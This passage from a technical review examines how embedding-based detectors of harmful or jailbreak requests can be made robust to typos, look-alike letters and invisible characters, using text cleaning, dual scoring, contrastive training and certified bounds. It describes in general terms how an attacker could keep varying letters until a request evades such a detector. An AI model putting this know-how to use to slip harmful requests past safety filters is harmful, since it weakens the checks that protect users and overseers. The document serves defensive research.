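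Tests on English text can't reveal these problems. Mady and colleagues tested only English and say it is still unknown whether their cleaning works for non-Latin scripts.

### Changing only words that mix alphabets

One reply to this objection is to map look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. The examples use the same small table.

| Text | Mapping everywhere | Mapping only in mixed words |
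|---|---|---|
| "weather" with a Cyrillic "а" | weather | weather |
| хорошо (Russian, "well") | xopoшo | No change |
| РОТ (Russian, "mouth") | POT | No change |
| "море" (Russian, "sea") with a Latin "o" | мope | мope |
| ρgh (a formula for water pressure) | pgh | pgh |

The restriction protects ordinary Russian, but it misses an English-looking word typed entirely in Cyrillic letters. It still damages a Russian word that contains one Latin letter by mistake. The software can fix that by converting the stray letter to the alphabet used by most of the word, which restores "море". Formulas that combine Greek and Latin letters remain a problem, and a service with many technical users may need exceptions for them.

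Another approach is to treat the change itself as evidence. Shill and Nandi mention a detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that gives its classifier the difference between the raw and the cleaned text. A classifier that detected harmful requests this way would need plenty of harmless text in other scripts in its training data, or it could learn to treat those scripts as a sign of harm.

### Scoring both versions

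The detector can also avoid choosing between the versions. It scores the raw text $x$ and the cleaned text $n(x)$, and keeps the higher score:

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max\big(s(x),\, s(n(x))\big) .$$

Flagging a request when either the original or the cleaned text crosses a fixed threshold can't lower recall. Harmful Russian requests, for example, keep their original score even if cleaning ruins the text. The encoder has to run twice only when cleaning changes the text.

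For harmless requests, however, there are now two chances of a false alarm. If $a$ is the false-positive rate on raw text, $b$ the rate on cleaned text, and $c$ the share of harmless requests flagged in both versions, the new rate is

$$a + b - c .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1%, the result lies between 1%, if the detector flags the same requests both times, and 2%, if it flags no request twice. Taking the higher score also keeps every false alarm that cleaning would have removed. In Shill and Nandi's test with invisible characters, the detector that flagged 98% of altered human-written documents would still flag them.

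*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) ran an OpenAI moderation model on 18,373 informal sentences in English, Korean and Vietnamese, and on versions rewritten in standard form. The model flagged 7.02% of the originals and 7.63% of the rewritten versions. Its verdict changed for 385 sentences, which implies about 248 new flags and 137 lost ones. Flagging a sentence when the model flags either version would raise the rate to about 8.4%, a fifth more flags than checking only the originals. These rates cover all sentences, not only harmless ones, so the number of false alarms among the extra flags is unknown.

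A developer can restore the old false-positive rate by setting the threshold using the higher of each request's two scores. If the scores of harmless requests follow the same bell curve in both versions, a 1% false-positive rate on one version alone puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst case, the two versions flag entirely different harmless requests, so each may flag only 0.5%, and the threshold rises to 2.58 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold increases by 0.02. This makes harmful requests in ordinary spelling more likely to be missed, and scoring both versions doesn't help catch them because both get the same score.

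The extra false alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose a detector flags 1% of 10,000 harmless requests before cleaning. Cleaning changes 500 of the requests, mostly because they contain accents, Cyrillic or formulas, and causes 20 more false alarms among those 500. The overall false alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but the rate among the 500 changed requests rises by 4 percentage points.

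| Harmless requests | Number | Flagged, raw text only | Flagged, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged by cleaning | 9,500 | 95 (1.0%) | 95 (1.0%) |
| Changed by cleaning | 500 | 5 (1.0%) | 25 (5.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 120 (1.2%) |

The overall false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, while the rate for the affected users rises fivefold. Resetting the threshold for all requests together could bring the overall rate back to 1.0% and still leave these users with a rate several times higher than everyone else's. *NormDetect* (2026), a study of machine-written web text, describes the same problem across website sections, where a threshold set on a mixture of sections can flag far more human writing in one than in the others. Developers who score both versions therefore need to check the false-positive rate separately for the requests that cleaning changes.

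## Training encoders to ignore spelling and encoding

Cleaning the text can't reliably repair a misspelling that is one letter away from several words. A developer who has the encoder's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can instead train the encoder to produce similar embeddings for misspelled and correctly spelled versions of the same text.

### Contrastive training on noisy pairs

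Sentence encoders usually learn from pairs of related texts, such as a statement and another that follows from it. Contrastive training raises the similarity within each pair and lowers the similarity between texts from different pairs. To make an encoder tolerate typos, a developer adds pairs of a clean sentence and a copy with typos.

Training processes a batch of $B$ pairs at a time. If $e_i$ is the embedding of clean sentence $i$ and $e'_i$ that of its noisy copy, both of length 1, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

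$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(e_i \cdot e'_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(e_i \cdot e'_j / T)} .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter and is commonly set to around 0.05. The fraction approaches 1 when the sentence is much more similar to its own copy than to the copies of other sentences.

In an example batch of three sentences with $T = 0.05$, one sentence has a similarity of 0.60 to its own misspelled copy, and 0.60 and 0.50 to the misspelled copies of the other two. The fraction is 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. If training raises the first similarity to 0.80, the fraction becomes 0.98 and the loss 0.02. Giving every text the same embedding would raise the loss to 1.10, because the fraction would be one third.

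The loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. If all three fell by 0.20, to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the loss would still be 0.02, but a detector with a fixed threshold could miss the request. A low loss doesn't guarantee a high similarity $c$ between the clean and altered text, so developers have to measure $c$ after training.

### Two experiments from August 2026

Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT with the same contrastive loss. For one of them, they replaced half of the training pairs with pairs that matched a clean sentence to a version of it with random character errors. With 10% of characters altered, the ordinary model kept 52% of its quality on the sentence similarity test, and the model trained on noisy pairs kept 59%. Training on noisy pairs slightly reduced quality on clean text.

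This training helped only with character errors. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors slowed the decay under character noise just as well and preserved the encoder's tolerance of missing words, so it seems the better default. The tests didn't include homoglyphs or invisible characters.

In the other experiment, the comparison mentioned earlier, a character-level encoder called CANINE kept 70% of its quality on text with character errors, while three encoders with ordinary tokenizers kept about half. All four had the same contrastive training and kept 85% to 90% when 10% of the words were missing, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character errors. An encoder that reads every letter must still work out the intended word when a letter is wrong. Training CANINE on noisy pairs might have reduced its remaining loss, but Tao and colleagues did not do this.

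They had less success with models that were already trained. Fine-tuning the last four layers on noisy pairs reduced accuracy on other tasks to almost zero. Smaller training steps avoided this but improved accuracy on noisy text by only 5 to 8 points in classifying reviews as positive or negative. These were probably text-generating models, judging by the measures reported, so encoders may respond differently. *Noise-robust Dense Retrieval Via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* reports that aligning a search encoder with noisy text after its main training worked about as well as including noisy queries from the start.

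### Typo-robust search

Researchers have worked on this problem longest in search. The usual design there is a dual encoder, which resembles an example-matching detector. It embeds queries and passages separately, then ranks the passages by similarity to the query.

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, found that a single typo could sharply reduce retrieval and ranking accuracy. They used data augmentation, replacing some training queries with misspelled copies while keeping the correct passages the same.

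Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, combined augmentation with a contrastive loss that pairs each query with its misspelled copy. They tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and 8.8 million passages. A query scores 1 if a correct passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and 0 if none is in the first ten. Without either method, the average score fell from 0.281 on clean queries to 0.151 on misspelled ones. On misspelled queries, augmentation alone raised the average to 0.220, the contrastive loss alone to 0.194, and the two together to 0.228.

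Augmentation may have helped more because it trains the encoder to match a misspelled query directly with the passage it should find. A detector's developer could likewise pair misspelled requests with the reference examples they should match, as well as with correctly spelled versions of the same requests.

#### CharacterBERT and self-teaching

Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers on Queries with Typos*, traced much of dense retrievers' difficulty with typos to the tokenizer. BERT has one token for "information" but splits "infromation" into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". One typo changed two or three tokens in about three quarters of nearly 7,000 test queries, which averaged only seven tokens each.

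They therefore used CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector for each word from its letters, so a typo inside a word can't split it. They also introduced self-teaching, which trains the encoder to rank passages for a misspelled query as it does for the clean one. The method converts the similarities between a query $q$ and the passages $d_1, \ldots, d_M$ into shares that add up to 1:

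$$p_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot d_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(q \cdot d_j)} .$$

If $p'_i$ are the shares for the misspelled query, the added loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i} ,$$

which is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. For example, if the clean query gives three passages shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the misspelled one gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is 0.18.

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, extended this to dual self-teaching, which also ranks queries for each passage. This moves different queries further apart, so a misspelled query is less likely to end up near the wrong one. They retrained the earlier methods under the same conditions and tested all the methods on MS MARCO, with one typo in each misspelled query.

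| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, misspelled | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
| Augmentation | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT without training on misspelled queries raised the score by only 0.019, while training BERT on such queries raised it by 0.084. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found more benefit from reading characters than from training on noisy pairs. The studies differ in their encoders, tasks and amount of noise, so they don't show which method is generally better. In search, combining the two worked best. One typo lowered the score of CharacterBERT trained with dual self-teaching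 by 13%, compared with 57% for BERT trained only on clean queries.

The same five typo generators produced the training and test queries, which favours the trained encoders. However, the methods also helped on 60 real misspelled queries from a search engine's logs. On a different ranking score, also with a maximum of 1, CharacterBERT rose from 0.268 with clean training to 0.529 with dual self-teaching, still well below its 0.673 on the corrected queries.

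#### Several noisy copies per query

Tasawong and colleagues also varied the number of misspelled copies of each training query. With BERT, one copy gave a score of 0.251 on misspelled queries after 18 hours of training on one graphics processor. Twenty copies gave 0.260 after 23 hours. Using 40 or 60 copies didn't improve the score further, and training took 31 and 39 hours.

In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) averaged the contrastive loss over all of these copies at each training step instead of drawing one. By then, more elaborate training brought only small gains. The score on misspelled MS MARCO queries rose from 0.170 to 0.178 for an encoder trained with the contrastive loss, and from 0.259 to 0.261 for one trained with dual self-teaching.

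### Newer search encoders

Choosing a newer encoder may help as much as training one to ignore typos. Li and colleagues put one typo in each MS MARCO query and measured how much each encoder's ranking score fell. Contriever, an older BERT-style encoder, lost about 42% of its score. BGE-M3, which Alanova and colleagues used in their jailbreak detector, lost about 17%. Three general-purpose encoders built from large language models lost 6% to 12%. BERT lost 23% after dual self-teaching, but that result comes from a different study, which used a different ranking score.

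Li and colleagues suggest that the newer encoders may benefit from the noisy web text in their training data, but they did not test this. Two encoders trained for searches that require reasoning lost about 27%. One of these, ReasonEmbed, builds on the Qwen3 language model, as does one of the three more robust encoders. Later training for another purpose may reduce an encoder's tolerance of typos, so developers should repeat their spelling tests after any fine-tuning.

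Typos still affect complete systems that use older encoders. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a language model answered questions using passages that Contriever retrieved. In one configuration, spelling errors reduced accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on one dataset and from 27.6% to 17.6% on another. Part of the drop may be due to how the language model handled the misspelled questions rather than to the encoder.

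### Adding a small network

Developers who can't retrain an encoder may be able to correct its output. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, froze BERT's weights and used a laptop to train a small network, a contrastive denoising autoencoder, on its embeddings. One half of the network compresses an embedding from 768 numbers to 128, and the other is trained to rebuild the original. The compressing half has about 0.56 million parameters, half a percent of BERT's 110 million.

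The training adds two losses. A contrastive loss brings the compressed embeddings of a sentence and its altered copy together. A reconstruction loss keeps information about the sentence from being lost:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{768}\left( \|\hat{z}' - z\|^2 + \|\hat{z} - z\|^2 \right) .$$

Here $z$ is BERT's embedding of the clean sentence, and $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}'$ are the network's reconstructions of $z$ from the clean and altered sentences. Both should match $z$.

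Heydari and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, deleted them or masked them, but didn't change any spelling. They used each altered sentence to search for its original among 3,000 sentences. With 90% of the content words deleted, the network found the original 47% of the time, compared with 13% for the next best method. With 10% of the content words altered, all the methods performed about equally well.

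The large gains thus came from sentences that had lost most of their content. Such stability may not be desirable in a detector, since deleting most of a request's content words can change its meaning. The comparison also favours the new network, which had trained on these kinds of alteration. The network has not yet been tested on typos or on any practical task.

A network of this kind can't recover information that the encoder has lost. If "Hokkaidō" and "Éire" have the same embedding, the network will give the same output for both.

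Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, put a small network before the encoder instead. When BERT's tokenizer would split a word into pieces, the network replaces their vectors with a single vector built from the word's letters and pieces. It learns to give "misspelling" a vector close to that of "mispelling" but far from that of "dispelling", which looks similar but means something else. This improved BERT and the older FastText word embeddings by about 1.4 to 6.8 percentage points on noisy text. The method works only if the developer can change the vectors that enter the encoder, which hosted services normally don't allow.

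### Choosing between training and cleaning

The methods require different access and cause different amounts of work when a developer adds them to an existing detector.

| | Cleaning | Training the encoder | Small network on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | The text | The encoder's weights | The embeddings |
| Extra work per request | Text processing | None | One pass through the network |
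| Stored examples | Recompute those that cleaning changes | Recompute all | Pass the stored embeddings through the network |
| Threshold | Check again | Set again | Set again |
| Altered text restored exactly | Same embedding | No special benefit | No special benefit |
| Other misspellings | Only if a corrector finds the right word | Can move closer to the original | Untested for the denoising autoencoder |

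Training an encoder takes far more computing time than cleaning the text, but re-encoding the examples afterwards takes little. Encoding Alanova and colleagues' 13,811 examples one at a time would take about nine minutes at the 37.6 milliseconds per request that Ahmed and colleagues measured for their system, compared with almost four days for the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. A developer can also avoid re-encoding the examples by training only the encoder that processes requests and keeping the stored embeddings from the old one. Either way, the developer still needs to reset the threshold using harmless requests, because training can also change how similar those requests are to the examples.

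Either approach can reduce accuracy on clean text. Chen and colleagues report that a spelling corrector lowered BERT's accuracy on one task by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and note that changing "aleph" to "alpha" could alter a mathematical statement. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) reports that spell checkers often flag new technical terms such as "agentic". In the search experiments, however, training on typos barely changed the scores for clean queries.

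Tao and colleagues likewise say that training on noisy text preserved two language models' accuracy on clean text. Their table supports this in only two of four tests, and accuracy fell by 3 and 4 points in the other two.

None of these training studies reports how many false alarms occur at a fixed threshold. Training that brings misspellings close to the intended words could also bring harmless words close to harmful ones that differ by one letter. Developers should include such harmless words in the training batches and the tests.

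Training also transfers less predictably than cleaning to new kinds of change. Tasawong and colleagues note that their method for generating misspelled queries assumes the English alphabet, and that supporting languages with other alphabets would take further work. A look-alike table used for cleaning also misses letters that it doesn't list, but a developer can read the table to see which letters it covers.

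Training can't guarantee that equivalent strings get the same embedding, so it makes sense to normalize them and remove unwanted invisible characters before tokenization, then train the encoder to handle the misspellings that remain.

### Deliberate changes and certified guarantees

The training results, like the earlier measurements, are averages over errors that were not designed to defeat the encoder. Someone who can see a detector's verdicts can change their spelling in response.

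Substituting one letter of the English alphabet in a 60-letter request can produce 1,500 different versions. If a detector catches 99% of them, a random substitution causes a miss only 1% of the time, but someone who needs just one miss can keep trying until they find one of the 15 versions that work. An average flip rate doesn't show whether such versions exist.

The effect of a typo depends on which word it changes. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) also tested typos in words, typically names, that a query shared with the correct passage. Their best encoder scored 0.291 on clean queries, 0.228 with typos in random words, and 0.176 with typos in shared words. The loss nearly doubled even though the words were chosen without regard to how the encoder responded. The encoders also did worse when the misspelled word was rare in the training data.

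A certified guarantee would cover the worst case. It is a proof that the detector still flags a request $x$ after every change in a stated set $S(x)$:

$$s(x') \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x) .$$

For small sets, a developer can obtain this by testing every version. At 37.6 milliseconds each, testing the 1,500 versions with one substitution takes about a minute, and testing the 1.1 million with two takes nearly 12 hours. There are about 535 million versions with three. Larger sets therefore need mathematical bounds on the encoder's output that cover many versions at once.

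The earlier bound on cosine similarity shows how demanding this can be. If a request scores 0.85 and the threshold is 0.75, the bound guarantees the same verdict only when $c$ is at least about 0.986. In the MiniLM measurements, typos lowered $c$ to 0.775 on average. The detector might still flag many of those texts, but the bound can't prove that it would. A useful proof would have to account for the direction in which the embedding moves, or rely on an encoder trained so that the embedding moves much less.

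Developers could then report certified recall, the share of harmful test requests that the detector provably catches under every allowed change. This figure would hold for those requests even against someone who knows exactly how the detector works, as long as they make only allowed changes. It would not cover paraphrases or other character changes.

Normalization provides a narrow guarantee that all spellings it merges get the same verdict. Contrastive training and self-teaching provide no such guarantee, even when an encoder handles random typos well.
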